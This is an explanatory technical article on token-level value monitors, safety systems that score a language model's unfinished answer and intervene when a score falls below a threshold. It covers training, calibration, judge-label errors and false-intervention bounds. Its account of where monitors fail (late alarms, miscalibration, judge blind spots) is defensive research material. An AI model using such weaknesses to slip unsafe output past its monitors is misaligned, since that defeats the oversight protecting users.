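# Token-level value monitors for language models: catching unsafe continuations without disrupting safe ones

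## How a language model writes an answer, and where a monitor can step in

A token-level value monitor is a program that scores a language model's answer as the model writes it, estimating how likely the finished answer is to be safe. The monitor updates the score after every token, the word or piece of a word that the model adds at each step. Once any score falls below a set threshold, the system intervenes. An answer is "safe" if the complete text passes a fixed test for harm, and researchers often have a second language model apply that test by following written instructions.

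Developers already train language models to avoid harmful answers, and the training mostly works. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on three collections of safety test prompts, 84, 76 and 86 percent of a model's answers were harmless without a monitor. A monitor is needed for the remaining answers, but it should leave most answers alone because any change can make an answer less helpful, less coherent or worse in style.

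### One token at a time

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens. It takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus the answer so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system then samples one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The answer ends when the system samples a special end-of-answer token.

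Because of the random draw, the same prompt can lead to different answers, and an unfinished answer has many possible endings. In ordinary sampling, a drawn token is never revised, and it becomes part of the text from which the model continues.

Suppose a user asks how to get mold off bathroom tiles, and the answer begins "Mix bleach with". The model might give "water" a probability of 0.9 and "vinegar" 0.1. Diluted bleach is ordinary cleaning advice, but bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine, a poisonous gas, so a harmless-looking opening can turn unsafe at the next draw. An alarming opening can also still lead to a safe answer. Suppose the model draws "vinegar" and then "and". If "scrub" comes next, the answer is recommending the mixture, but if "you" comes next, the sentence may become a useful warning, such as "Mix bleach with vinegar and you release a poisonous gas, so never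 combine them".

The table gives invented but plausible scores for these branches. The estimated value is a predictor's estimate of the probability that the model will finish safely if it continues from that point. The running minimum is the lowest estimate so far in that answer.

| Answer so far | Estimated value | Running minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Mix bleach with | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mix bleach with water | 0.99 | 0.93 |
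| Mix bleach with vinegar | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Mix bleach with vinegar and | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Mix bleach with vinegar and you | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Mix bleach with vinegar and scrub | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the warning, the score recovers to 0.95 as soon as "you" appears, but the running minimum stays at 0.41.

Real answers branch in the same way. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a model that checks answers as they appear, gives the example of an answer that opens with what one would first need to synthesize a compound. It could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. The report also describes answers that begin by declining and then supply the procedure anyway. Even a harmful answer consists largely of unremarkable text. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) labeled individual words in about 29,000 prompt-and-answer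 pairs, a collection they call FineHarm. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, about 33 percent of the words were labeled harmful. That figure depends partly on the labeling rule, which marked only content words, such as nouns and verbs, in sentences that a language model had judged harmful. Counted by whole sentences, the harmful share was 46 percent.

### What a small predictor can read

Before producing next-token probabilities, the model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each position in the text. The hidden state encodes much of the information the model has computed about the prefix. It has 4,096 entries in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a fairly small open model that Einbinder and colleagues used. Their predictor is a three-layer neural network, trained on answers whose safety is known, that turns those entries into a single score. The layer sizes they give imply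 about 34 million adjustable weights, roughly half a percent of the language model's 7 billion. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a simpler method, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers at each token.

Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a commercial service generally lack. It also ties the predictor to one model. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give both as reasons to use a separate monitor that needs only the text. This requires running a second model alongside the first, but the second model need not be large. The HaloGuard monitor has 0.8 billion weights, and Lenin and colleagues found that it took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when one graphics processor handled 64 answers at once.

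### Checking the prompt, the finished answer, or every step

Most existing safeguards act before the model starts writing or after it finishes. Microsoft, for example, lets customers of its Foundry platform scan the user's prompt and the final output. For agents, which act through software tools, customers can also scan the tool calls and their results.

A check on the prompt can stop a harmful request before the model starts writing, but it cannot stop harm that first appears in the answer. Lenin and colleagues describe an innocent question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs. A prompt check can also block requests that would have received a harmless answer. For example, someone who asks about arson techniques might receive an explanation of how investigators trace fires. In the FineHarm collection, 6,091 of the 18,768 answers to harmful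 prompts were benign, and 160 of the 10,314 answers to harmless prompts were harmful. Li and colleagues generated some of the answers with a model stripped of its safety training, so these counts do not estimate how often either mismatch happens in ordinary use, but they do show that a harmful prompt can get a safe answer and a harmless prompt an unsafe one.

A classifier has the most evidence when it waits for the finished answer. But most chat services stream their answers, showing text to the user as the model produces it, so by then the user has already read any harmful part. Holding the text back until the check is done would prevent this, but the answer would no longer stream. OpenAI warns in its developer guide *Streaming API responses* that partial answers may be harder to evaluate, and the moderation scores it offers alongside an answer arrive only once the full output exists. Amazon's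 cloud service, AWS, reduces the problem by scanning streamed text in chunks. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that customers can either hold each chunk until the scan is complete or show chunks at once and risk inappropriate text appearing before the block takes effect. A check at the end also comes too late to redirect the answer, so the operator can only withhold or replace what the model has already written.

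A monitor that scores every step can interrupt an answer before all or most of the harmful part appears. Li and colleagues trained a monitor that classified answers about as accurately as checks on the complete text, after seeing on average only the first 18 percent of the tokens. Such systems are already in commercial use. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers have been able to stop an answer mid-stream since the Claude 4 models. The company lists these interruptions separately from rejected inputs and refusals the model writes itself.

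Step-by-step scoring is limited because the rest of the answer does not exist yet, and *FreoStream* (2026) centers its design on this limitation. *SentGuard* (2026) makes a related objection to working token by token, arguing that a token is only a fragment of meaning and that decisions about fragments are unstable. It instead checks whole sentences and releases them once they pass, so the user waits up to a sentence for each verdict. The objection to token-level decisions applies most strongly to monitors that judge whether the text so far is already harmful. A value monitor predicts how the answer is likely to end, so it can give "Mix bleach with vinegar and" a sensible score even though the sentence is incomplete, but the prediction may be wrong.

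A monitor that scores each step can also end up unintentionally judging only the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with matched pairs, in which the same prompt has a safe and an unsafe answer, so a monitor has to use the answer to distinguish them. Their first monitor handled only 13.9 percent of the pairs correctly. This was because 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could do well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. The researchers then trained it further on 106,043 answers written to correct this fault. About half of the unsafe ones turned harmful partway through. Averaging the new version with the old one cut false alarms on six benchmarks by 38 percent.

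Operators can combine these checks. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a system with one component that classifies the prompt and another that classifies each token of the answer. A step-by-step monitor then has to handle only the answers to prompts that pass the first check.

### The loop

In its basic form the monitor repeats four operations:

1. The base model, meaning the language model as it would write with no monitor acting on it, proposes the next token.
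2. The predictor scores the prefix with that token included.
3. The system updates the running minimum.
4. If the running minimum is at or above the threshold *c*, the token stands and the loop starts again. If it is below *c*, the system uses a fallback, such as drawing another token or stopping.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule as an alarm at the first score below the threshold. The two versions agree because the running minimum drops below *c* at that same step. The central example of such a monitor is value-filtered decoding (Einbinder and colleagues), which rejects a proposed token if its score is below the threshold and tries another. If the system scores a token before displaying it, the reader never sees the token that sets off the alarm.

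With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm at "vinegar" in the cleaning example. This stops the dangerous recommendation early but also disrupts the warning. With a threshold of 0.3, the warning goes through unchanged, but the dangerous version continues until "scrub". By then, a user watching the stream may already have read "Mix bleach with vinegar and".

### Two ways to be wrong

A monitor can miss an unsafe answer, or it can intervene in an answer that would have been safe. The detection rate is the share of unsafe answers that set off an alarm. The false intervention rate is the share of safe answers in which the monitor intervenes. After an intervention, nobody can observe how the original answer would have ended, so researchers can instead let the base model finish its answers undisturbed, label them, and then work out which ones would have set off the alarm.

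Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Let *m* be the lowest score in a finished answer. The false intervention rate is the probability that *m* < *c* among safe answers, and the detection rate is the same probability among unsafe ones. Raising *c* from 0.3 to 0.5 adds an alarm for every answer, safe or unsafe, whose *m* lies between those numbers, so neither rate can fall. If the range contains both kinds of answer, both rates rise. Detection improves without more false interventions only if the range contains unsafe answers and no safe ones.

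A correct alarm can also come too late. Kavumba and colleagues tested their largest monitor on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. The monitor raised the alarm by the end of that sentence in 92.6 percent of cases, later in 2.5 percent, and never in 4.9 percent. In 91 percent of the answers the marked sentence was the first, so the result is weak evidence about answers that start well and turn harmful later.

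How many unsafe answers a monitor catches at a given false alarm rate depends on the score it uses. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, with wrong solutions standing in for unsafe answers. They changed only the score and kept the data and alarm rules the same. One score came from a separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning. The other was the lowest probability the writing model gave any token in each step, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. With the permitted false alarm rate set at about 30 percent, monitors using the trained judge caught more than 90 percent of the wrong solutions, while those using the writing model's own probabilities caught about half.

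## The value of an unfinished answer, and how it is estimated

The scores in the bleach example were estimates of the value, the probability that the base model will finish safely from a given prefix. Einbinder and colleagues define it through a label *r* for the finished answer, which is 1 if the answer passes the safety test and 0 if it fails. After *t* tokens, the value is

*V*ₜ = P(*r* = 1 | the prompt and the first *t* tokens of the answer),

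where the base model draws all the remaining tokens. Because *r* can only be 0 or 1, this probability equals the average label over all the ways the model could complete the answer, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it. Before the first token, the value is the share of the model's answers to that prompt that are safe. After the last token, nothing remains to be drawn, and the value is simply the label.

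The value depends on the prefix, the base model and the safety test. One model may almost always continue "Mix bleach with vinegar and" with a warning while another rarely does, so the same prefix could have a value of 0.95 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. Sampling settings also affect the value because they change how likely each continuation is.

### Each value is the average of the next ones

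In the bleach example, the value after "Mix bleach with" is the average of the values for "water" (0.99) and "vinegar" (0.41), weighted by each word's probability: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.41 ≈ 0.93. The value after "Mix bleach with vinegar and" is calculated the same way. If the model writes "you" with probability 0.4 and "scrub" with probability 0.6, and their values are 0.95 and 0.05, the result is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41.

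On average, the next token leaves the value unchanged, which makes the sequence of values a martingale. "Water" is likely and raises the value slightly, "vinegar" is unlikely and lowers it a lot, and the two changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities. If the model nearly always writes "and" after "vinegar", that word adds almost no information and the value stays at 0.41. Only the true value is sure to behave this way, and a trained predictor's estimates can drift steadily downward through an ordinary answer.

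### Scores that are easy to mistake for the value

Some monitors score only the harm already in the text. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how its developers labeled data for such a monitor. For each prefix of an unsafe answer, they sampled continuations and checked how many were unsafe, much as one would estimate the prefix's value. They then had a language model judge the prefix alone, without guessing what came next, and marked a token as unsafe only if both tests agreed. They added the judge because a model may be prone to harmful continuations even when the token itself is harmless. A value monitor's score should capture that tendency. Kavumba and colleagues give the example "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a detector of existing harm may pass it, but its value is low if the model usually goes on to supply them.

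In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) track the harm in a partial answer as it grows and subtract it from a fixed budget. Unlike the value, which is a forecast, the remaining budget reflects only the harm so far.

A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two complete answers people would prefer. Developers usually train only its score at the final token, so training does not directly constrain its scores at earlier tokens. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested seven ordinary reward models on pairs of answers cut in half. The models picked the preferred answer 48 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. On complete answers, the same models were right 84 to 94 percent of the time. Even a reward model that worked on unfinished answers would predict how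 much people will like the finished answer, on an arbitrary scale, not the probability that it is safe.

In control theory, the branch of engineering behind safety systems for cars and aircraft, "value" can mean a worst case. It is based on a margin, a number that measures the distance to failure and turns negative once failure occurs. For a shopping assistant that must leave its user enough to live on, the margin could be the user's bank balance minus their monthly cost of living. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety value of a situation as the lowest margin the system will ever reach if it acts as safely as it can. If this value is negative, failure is unavoidable. BRT-Align, a system introduced in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025), applies the idea to text. It uses the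 lowest margin on the path where the model always picks its most probable token, instead of searching for the safest path.

These scores can all differ for the same prefix. The results below use the invented probabilities from the bleach example and assume a margin that becomes negative once the text recommends the mixture.

| Score | What it measures | "Mix bleach with vinegar and" |
|---|---|---|
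| Value | Probability of a safe finished answer | 0.41 |
| Harm already written | Whether the text so far is harmful | No clear harm yet |
| Reward model | Expected preference for a complete answer | No reliable meaning |
| Worst-case value, safest choices | Lowest future margin under the best control | Positive, because "you" is available |
| Worst-case value, likeliest path | Lowest future margin if the likeliest token always wins | Negative, because "scrub" comes next |

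The likeliest-path score is brittle here because swapping the probabilities of "you" and "scrub" would turn it positive, even though 41 percent of the model's answers would still end badly. The safest-choices score shows whether a rescue is possible, but not how often one is needed. Only the value measures how many of the possible endings are safe, which an operator needs to know in order to leave safe answers alone.

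Kavumba and colleagues sampled 16 continuations per prefix, scored each for harm and normally trained the monitor on the average score. When they trained it on the highest score instead, which is closer to a worst case, it caught 95.1 percent of unsafe answers by the end of the first harmful sentence, up from 92.6 percent. False alarms on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones also rose, from 4.5 to 6.8 percent. Training on the lowest score reduced the share of unsafe answers caught by that point to 82.5 percent and false alarms to 4.1 percent.

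### Learning a probability from yes-or-no labels

A direct way to estimate this value is to let the base model finish the answer many times from the same prefix, label each result and take the share that is safe. Researchers call these sampled completions rollouts. With 16 rollouts and a true value of 0.5, the typical error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16), or 0.125. The method is far too slow for a live monitor because scoring every prefix of one 300-token answer would take 4,800 rollouts, and a judge would have to read each one.

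A cheaper way is to sample complete answers, label each one once and copy the label to all its tokens. This looks wrong, since the opening words of an unsafe answer may be harmless. But a predictor trained on such labels can still learn the value. Suppose many training answers pass through the same prefix and a share *v* of them are safe. If the predictor outputs *f* at that prefix, its average squared error is

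*v*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *v*)*f*² = (*f* − *v*)² + *v*(1 − *v*).

The last term does not depend on *f*, so the error is smallest when *f* = *v*. Nikulkov proves this for final outcomes with any score, not just 0 or 1. The result also holds for cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers use, which equals −log *f* for a safe answer and −log(1 − *f*) for an unsafe one. A copied label is in effect an estimate from a single rollout, so it is correct on average but extremely noisy.

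Kavumba and colleagues object that copying labels wrongly marks words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever an unsafe answer contains them. With enough data this would not matter, because "The" also opens many safe answers and the labels would average to the right proportion. The objection is stronger when data is limited. Beyond the first few tokens, nearly every prefix occurs only once, so the predictor must estimate its value from similar prefixes, and a large network may memorize the label instead. Copied labels also bias the estimates if the training answers don't represent what the base model writes. A predictor trained on answers that are half unsafe will underestimate the value for a model whose answers are unsafe 14 percent of the time.

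### The training recipe in value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues used copied labels and sampled answers from the base model itself, using prompts from three public collections, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. They trained on 5,000 prompts from each, with 24 answers per prompt for HH-RLHF (120,000 in total) and 16 for each of the others (80,000 each). When a prompt has both safe and unsafe answers, the network cannot do well by judging the prompt alone. Answers to the same prompt also tend to share their opening words, and conflicting labels on a shared opening pull its estimate toward the true proportion.

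The network that reads the hidden state has three layers. Each of the first two computes 4,096 weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to them. Without those functions, the three layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, known as a linear probe. The last layer produces one number, the logit *z*, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts it to an estimate between 0 and 1.

The core of the training loss is cross-entropy, averaged over the tokens of each answer so that long answers do not count for more than short ones. Because unsafe answers are rare, safe answers get a weight of 0.3 and unsafe ones 0.7. For the same reason, training uses focal loss, which multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the probability the network gave to the wrong label. A token in a safe answer with an estimate of 0.95 gets a factor of 0.05, and one with an estimate of 0.4 gets 0.6. Without this,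 the many easy safe answers would dominate training, and the network would learn little from the few hard or unsafe ones.

The final part is a smoothness penalty, equal to 0.1 times the average squared difference between the logits of neighboring tokens. Most tokens barely affect how an answer will end, so large jumps are usually noise. Noise is especially harmful in a monitor that uses the running minimum, because one accidental dip is enough to set off an alarm. But the penalty also discourages real jumps, such as the fall from 0.93 to 0.41 at "vinegar".

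Nikulkov tested how strong a penalty of this kind should be, using a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. A weight of 3 raised the model's accuracy on half-finished answers from 53 to 82 percent, with little loss of accuracy on complete ones. A weight of 10 was too strong, and accuracy fell to 77 percent on half-finished answers and from 93 to 87 percent on complete ones. Nikulkov also showed mathematically that adjusting neighboring scores toward each other leads to the wrong target, halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. Holding the later score fixed and moving only the earlier one toward it corrects this. The formula Einbinder and colleagues give does not hold the later score fixed, so their estimates may react too slowly when an answer suddenly changes direction.

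### Good ranking, poor probabilities

To test the network, Einbinder and colleagues divided each answer into four equal parts and averaged the token scores within each part. They first used these averages to compute ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROC-AUC ranged from 0.938 to 0.964 across the three collections and four parts.

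The ranking hardly improved as the answers went on. On BeaverTails, ROC-AUC fell from 0.957 in the first quarter to 0.938 in the last, although a perfect predictor would become more certain as fewer tokens remained. Most answers may settle early into being safe or unsafe, or the network may rely heavily on the prompt, which is available from the start. ROC-AUC cannot separate these explanations because it mostly compares answers to different prompts, so a predictor that only recognized dangerous prompts could also score well. On HH-RLHF, ROC-AUC was 0.985 for the shortest quarter of answers and 0.91 to 0.92 for the rest, so the easiest cases may be short refusals and other brief replies.

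The network did less well when the researchers treated any average score below 0.5 as a prediction that the answer was unsafe. Recall, the share of unsafe answers that this rule catches, ranged from 0.53 to 0.78. The lowest figure comes from the first quarter of BeaverTails answers, where the published rates imply that the network caught 61 of 115 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 12 of 885 safe ones. A live monitor responds to the lowest single score instead of the average, so at the same cut-off it would catch more unsafe answers and flag more safe ones.

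The estimates are also poor as probabilities. Expected calibration error measures this by grouping answers with similar estimates, comparing each group's average estimate with the share that turned out safe, and averaging the gaps. The trained network's error ranged from 0.13 to 0.20. A predictor that gave every answer an estimate of 1 would have an error equal to the unsafe share, about 0.13 on HH-RLHF and 0.12 on BeaverTails, so the network was no better calibrated than that on those two collections.

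Estimates can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every estimate would preserve that order and leave ROC-AUC unchanged, but the probabilities would be badly wrong. Conversely, a predictor that always output 0.86 would be well calibrated on a collection in which 86 percent of answers are safe, but it could not rank safe answers above unsafe ones.

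Some of the miscalibration comes from the training loss. Plain cross-entropy is minimized when the output equals the true value, but the class weights and the focal factor shift that minimum. The table shows the output that minimizes the modified loss at several true values, for an ideal network with unlimited data and no smoothness penalty.

| True value | Output that minimizes the loss |
|---|---|
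| 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 |

The distortion preserves the order of the values, so it does not affect ranking. But prefixes that are almost certainly safe score 0.1 to 0.2 too low, which is about the size of the calibration error the researchers measured. An operator therefore cannot assume that a threshold of 0.3 means a 30 percent chance of a safe ending. The distortion also makes the low recall more striking. With a cut-off of 0.5, an ideal network would flag every prefix with a true value below 0.7. That is a cautious rule, yet the real network still missed between a fifth and a half of the unsafe answers.

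### The judge behind the labels

These figures all measure agreement with another language model. Einbinder and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, label each answer as safe or unsafe according to written instructions. They compared its labels with their own on a balanced random sample of 280 answers and agreed with it on 256, or 91.4 percent. They had revised the instructions by hand to improve agreement, so this percentage may overstate the model's reliability if any of the 280 answers guided the revisions.

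An error rate of 8.6 percent matters more than it seems because unsafe answers are rare. Suppose the judge labeled 140 answers in the sample safe and 140 unsafe. Out of 1,000 ordinary HH-RLHF answers, it labels about 160 unsafe. If its 24 errors in the sample were split evenly between the two groups, the researchers would call about 218 of the 1,000 unsafe. That number would be about 133 if all the errors were safe answers labeled unsafe, and about 304 if all were unsafe answers labeled safe. The overall agreement rate does not show which of these is closest.

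Other errors come from the judge's instructions. Under them, any answer that contains an explicit slur is unsafe, even if it quotes or condemns the word or masks some of its letters. Specific criminal tactics that a reader could act on are also unsafe, even in advice on preventing crime. If a user asks whether a certain word is offensive, and the model names the slur and explains why to avoid it, the value drops to 0 as soon as the word appears because no ending can make the answer safe under this rule. An accurate predictor will learn to prevent such explanations, and the false intervention rate will not count these interventions because the judge has labeled the answers unsafe.

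One of the paper's examples shows that labels can be debatable. A user asks how to open all the fire hydrants in town. The base model replies that tampering with hydrants is illegal without permission, then gives steps "for those who are authorized", beginning with getting permission from the fire department. The judge labeled this reply unsafe. A reader could reasonably disagree because the reply describes a lawful procedure, even though the request was to open every hydrant.

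The researchers used the same judge model to measure whether the monitor made answers safer. If the judge has a consistent blind spot, the predictor will learn it and the evaluation will not reveal it. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was also one of the three base models, so in those runs it graded its own answers.

Other monitors use different tests of safety. Karnik and Bansal count a text as unsafe if a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets labels it offensive. A polite recommendation to mix bleach and vinegar would probably pass this test. Values from two systems are comparable only if both use the same test.

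### Cheaper labels and better estimates

The most direct way to improve on copied labels is to sample more rollouts. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 continuations for each training prefix, had a judge label them, and trained a monitor to predict the unsafe share. At each step, the monitor's input is the 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. These show some of the likely alternatives to what the model wrote and, unlike hidden states, can be compared across models from different developers.

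Huang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the share found by sampling. For Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from the PKU collection, their monitor had a Brier score of 0.014 and a calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.115 and 0.098 for the strongest existing method tested. A Brier score of 0.014 means a typical error of about 0.12, which is close to the sampling error of a 16-rollout estimate when the true value is near 0.5. The comparison gave the new monitor an advantage, since it was the only one trained on these targets and many of the 13 other methods were built to classify text rather than forecast it. The training prompts were all harmful and the test covered only the first 5 to 20 tokens of each answer, so the results do not establish that the monitor is well calibrated late in an answer or on everyday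 requests.

Kavumba and colleagues found that they could use rollouts to label only about every eighth prefix with little loss. Their monitor then missed 4.6 percent of unsafe answers, compared with 4.9 percent in their main setup, and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of difficult harmless answers, compared with 4.5 percent. They also reused labels across models, which works even when the models divide text into different tokens because each label belongs to a piece of text. A Gemma-based monitor with 1 billion weights, trained on transferred labels, missed 3.5 percent of unsafe answers. However, the labels came from rollouts by four models, so they describe how a typical model might continue the text rather than how any particular base model will.

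Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to train a probe without rollouts. Each answer has only one label, but training gives more weight to tokens the probe already scores as risky. In an unsafe answer, most of the weight goes to the harmful part and little to the harmless opening. Early in training, the probe's scores are similar across tokens, so all tokens count about equally, which keeps random errors from reinforcing themselves. The probe reads the base model's hidden states and adds less than 0.5 percent overhead to running it.

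This weighting fixes the problem of harmless openings with unsafe labels, but it also changes what the score measures. The method deliberately gives unsafe outcomes less weight at a harmless opening, even though they should lower the opening's value if it often leads to harm. The team's benchmark has the same goal and rewards monitors that stay inactive until unsafe content appears. A perfect value predictor could do badly on this benchmark because it would lower the score at "To build a bomb, first you must", before any unsafe content appears.

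Another approach uses the averaging property from the bleach example. Since each value is the average of the next ones, a predictor can learn by matching its estimate at each token to its estimate at the next, with only the last estimate tied to the label. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, which *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) adapts to classifying unfinished text. The network can use what it has learned about later prefixes to reduce noise in its estimates for earlier ones. Nikulkov combined this method with copied final scores and raised accuracy on half-finished answers from 60 to 89 percent for a model with 32 billion weights. A model with 1.7 billion weights improved only from 52 to 58 percent, which is discouraging for monitors that need to be small. These tests concern people's preferences between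 answers, and Nikulkov found that the scores still only approximated the expected final result, with larger errors for short prefixes.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) makes a predictor's estimates much more accurate by also giving it other answers to the same prompt, together with their scores. These answers show what the scoring rule rewards and how the model tends to respond. A live monitor has no scored answers to a new prompt unless the system first generates and judges several, which would delay the reply. During training, such answers are already available. The HH-RLHF data of Einbinder and colleagues, for instance, contain 23 others for every answer.

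## Why the lowest score so far triggers the alarm, and what a perfect score would cost

A monitor that acts on the lowest score so far ignores recoveries, such as the one in the bleach warning, because the system has to decide about "vinegar" when the model proposes it, before any recovery can happen.

At least one score has fallen below *c* exactly when the running minimum is below *c*, because the running minimum is the lowest score so far. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the reverse rule to AI agents, tracking the maximum because its score rises with danger. In both cases, one number per answer is enough to tell whether any given threshold would have set off an alarm.

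Take a safe answer whose value goes through 0.9, 0.6, 0.35, 0.8 and 1.0.

| Step | Value | Running minimum | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Continue | Continue |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Continue | Continue |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Continue | Alarm |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.35 | Continue | Alarm already raised |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.35 | Continue | Alarm already raised |

The answer goes through unchanged with a threshold of 0.3, but with 0.4 the system intervenes at step 3. This is a false intervention, since the answer would have ended safely. The score was still correct, because of 100 answers that reach a prefix with a value of 0.35, 65 will end badly, and the monitor can't tell from the prefix which ones. It can spare the other 35 only by letting all 100 continue.

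### Longer answers and passing dips

The running minimum can fall but never rise, so every extra token is another chance for it to drop below the threshold. Suppose that noise pushes a safe answer's score below the threshold at one token in a thousand, independently each time. An answer of 300 tokens then has a 26 percent chance of a false alarm, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 63 percent chance. In practice, neighboring scores tend to move together, so there are fewer independent chances for a false alarm, but longer answers are still at greater risk.

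Statisticians call a version of this problem peeking. A test with a 5 percent false positive rate will exceed that rate if a researcher repeats it after every new observation and stops at the first positive result. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a paper on recognizing AI-generated video as it streams, warns against setting a separate limit for each moment, because limits that may each be correct for their own moment together produce too many false alarms.

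If the score always equals the true value, the limit on false interventions does not depend on the length of the answer, unlike with a noisy score. Two quite different arguments lead to this limit.

### The odds of an unsafe ending as a fair game

Einbinder and colleagues work with the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − *V*)/*V*, where *V* is the value. These odds rise as the value falls, from 1 at a value of 0.5 to 4 at a value of 0.2. In answers that end safely, the next token leaves the odds unchanged on average, and their argument depends on this property.

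The bleach example shows this. After "Mix bleach with", the value is 0.932 before rounding, so the odds are 0.068/0.932, or 0.073. The model writes "water" 90 percent of the time, but among safe answers the share is slightly higher, 95.6 percent, because "water" more often leads to a safe ending. "Vinegar" makes up the other 4.4 percent. The odds are 0.0101 after "water" and 1.439 after "vinegar", and their average among safe answers is

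0.956 × 0.0101 + 0.044 × 1.439 ≈ 0.073,

the same as before.

The general proof is one line. Let the next token *y* have probability π(*y*) and lead to the value *V*(*y*). Among answers that end safely, *y* appears with probability π(*y*)*V*(*y*)/*V*. The average odds after the next token are therefore

Σ [π(*y*)*V*(*y*)/*V*] × [(1 − *V*(*y*))/*V*(*y*)] = Σ π(*y*)(1 − *V*(*y*))/*V* = (1 − *V*)/*V*.

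The *V*(*y*) terms cancel, and the last step uses the fact that each value is the average of the next ones.

A quantity that stays the same on average behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. In his 1939 thesis, Jean Ville proved what is now called Ville's inequality, which limits the probability that the money ever reaches a given amount. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) explains that if the gambler starts with one dollar and never risks more than they have, the probability of ever having *k* dollars or more is at most 1/*k*.

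To see why, suppose many gamblers play, and each stops on reaching *k* dollars. Stopping early does not make a fair game profitable, so they still hold one dollar on average. If a share *q* of them reach *k*, those gamblers alone contribute at least *kq* to the average. Nobody is in debt, so nothing offsets that contribution, and *kq* cannot exceed 1 however many rounds they play. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), a paper on analyzing neural recordings, uses the same result to show that researchers can check incoming data as often as they like without producing extra false positives.

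For the monitor, each safe answer is a gambler, and its money is the current odds divided by the starting odds. If a share *p* of the answers to a prompt are safe, the starting odds are (1 − *p*)/*p*. The value drops below *c* when the odds exceed (1 − *c*)/*c*. Dividing the second expression by the first gives *k*, the factor by which the odds must grow. By Ville's inequality, the share of safe answers to this prompt that ever set off the alarm is at most

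1/*k* = *c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

In the bleach example with a threshold of 0.5, the odds must rise almost fourteenfold, from 0.073 to 1, to trigger the alarm. This can happen in at most 7.3 percent of the safe continuations. "Vinegar" alone accounts for 4.4 percent, so dips anywhere else can trigger the alarm in at most another 2.9 percent, however long the answers are.

The published proof has a small gap. It assumes the value always lies strictly between 0 and 1, but after the last token the value equals the label, which is 0 or 1. Tokens that make an unsafe ending certain never occur in safe answers, so they drop out of the sum above, and the average odds can fall. The result still holds because Ville's inequality also covers games that are unfavorable to the gambler, as Shafer and colleagues note.

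### The same limit by counting answers

The limit also follows from counting. Suppose the base model writes 1,000 answers, of which 860 are safe and 140 unsafe, and the threshold is 0.5. Every unsafe answer ends with a value of 0, so all 140 set off the alarm. When an answer's value first falls below 0.5, it has less than a 50 percent chance of ending safely, so on average fewer than half of the flagged answers are safe. Since 140 of the flagged answers are unsafe, fewer than 140 are safe, which is at most about 16 percent of the 860 safe answers.

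For any threshold, let *P* be the share of all answers that are safe and *a* the share that are safe but flagged. The flagged answers make up *a* + (1 − *P*) of the total, and at most a fraction *c* of them are safe:

*a* ≤ *c*(*a* + 1 − *P*).

Solving for *a* and dividing by *P* gives the limit on the false intervention rate:

*a*/*P* ≤ *c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − *P*)/*P*.

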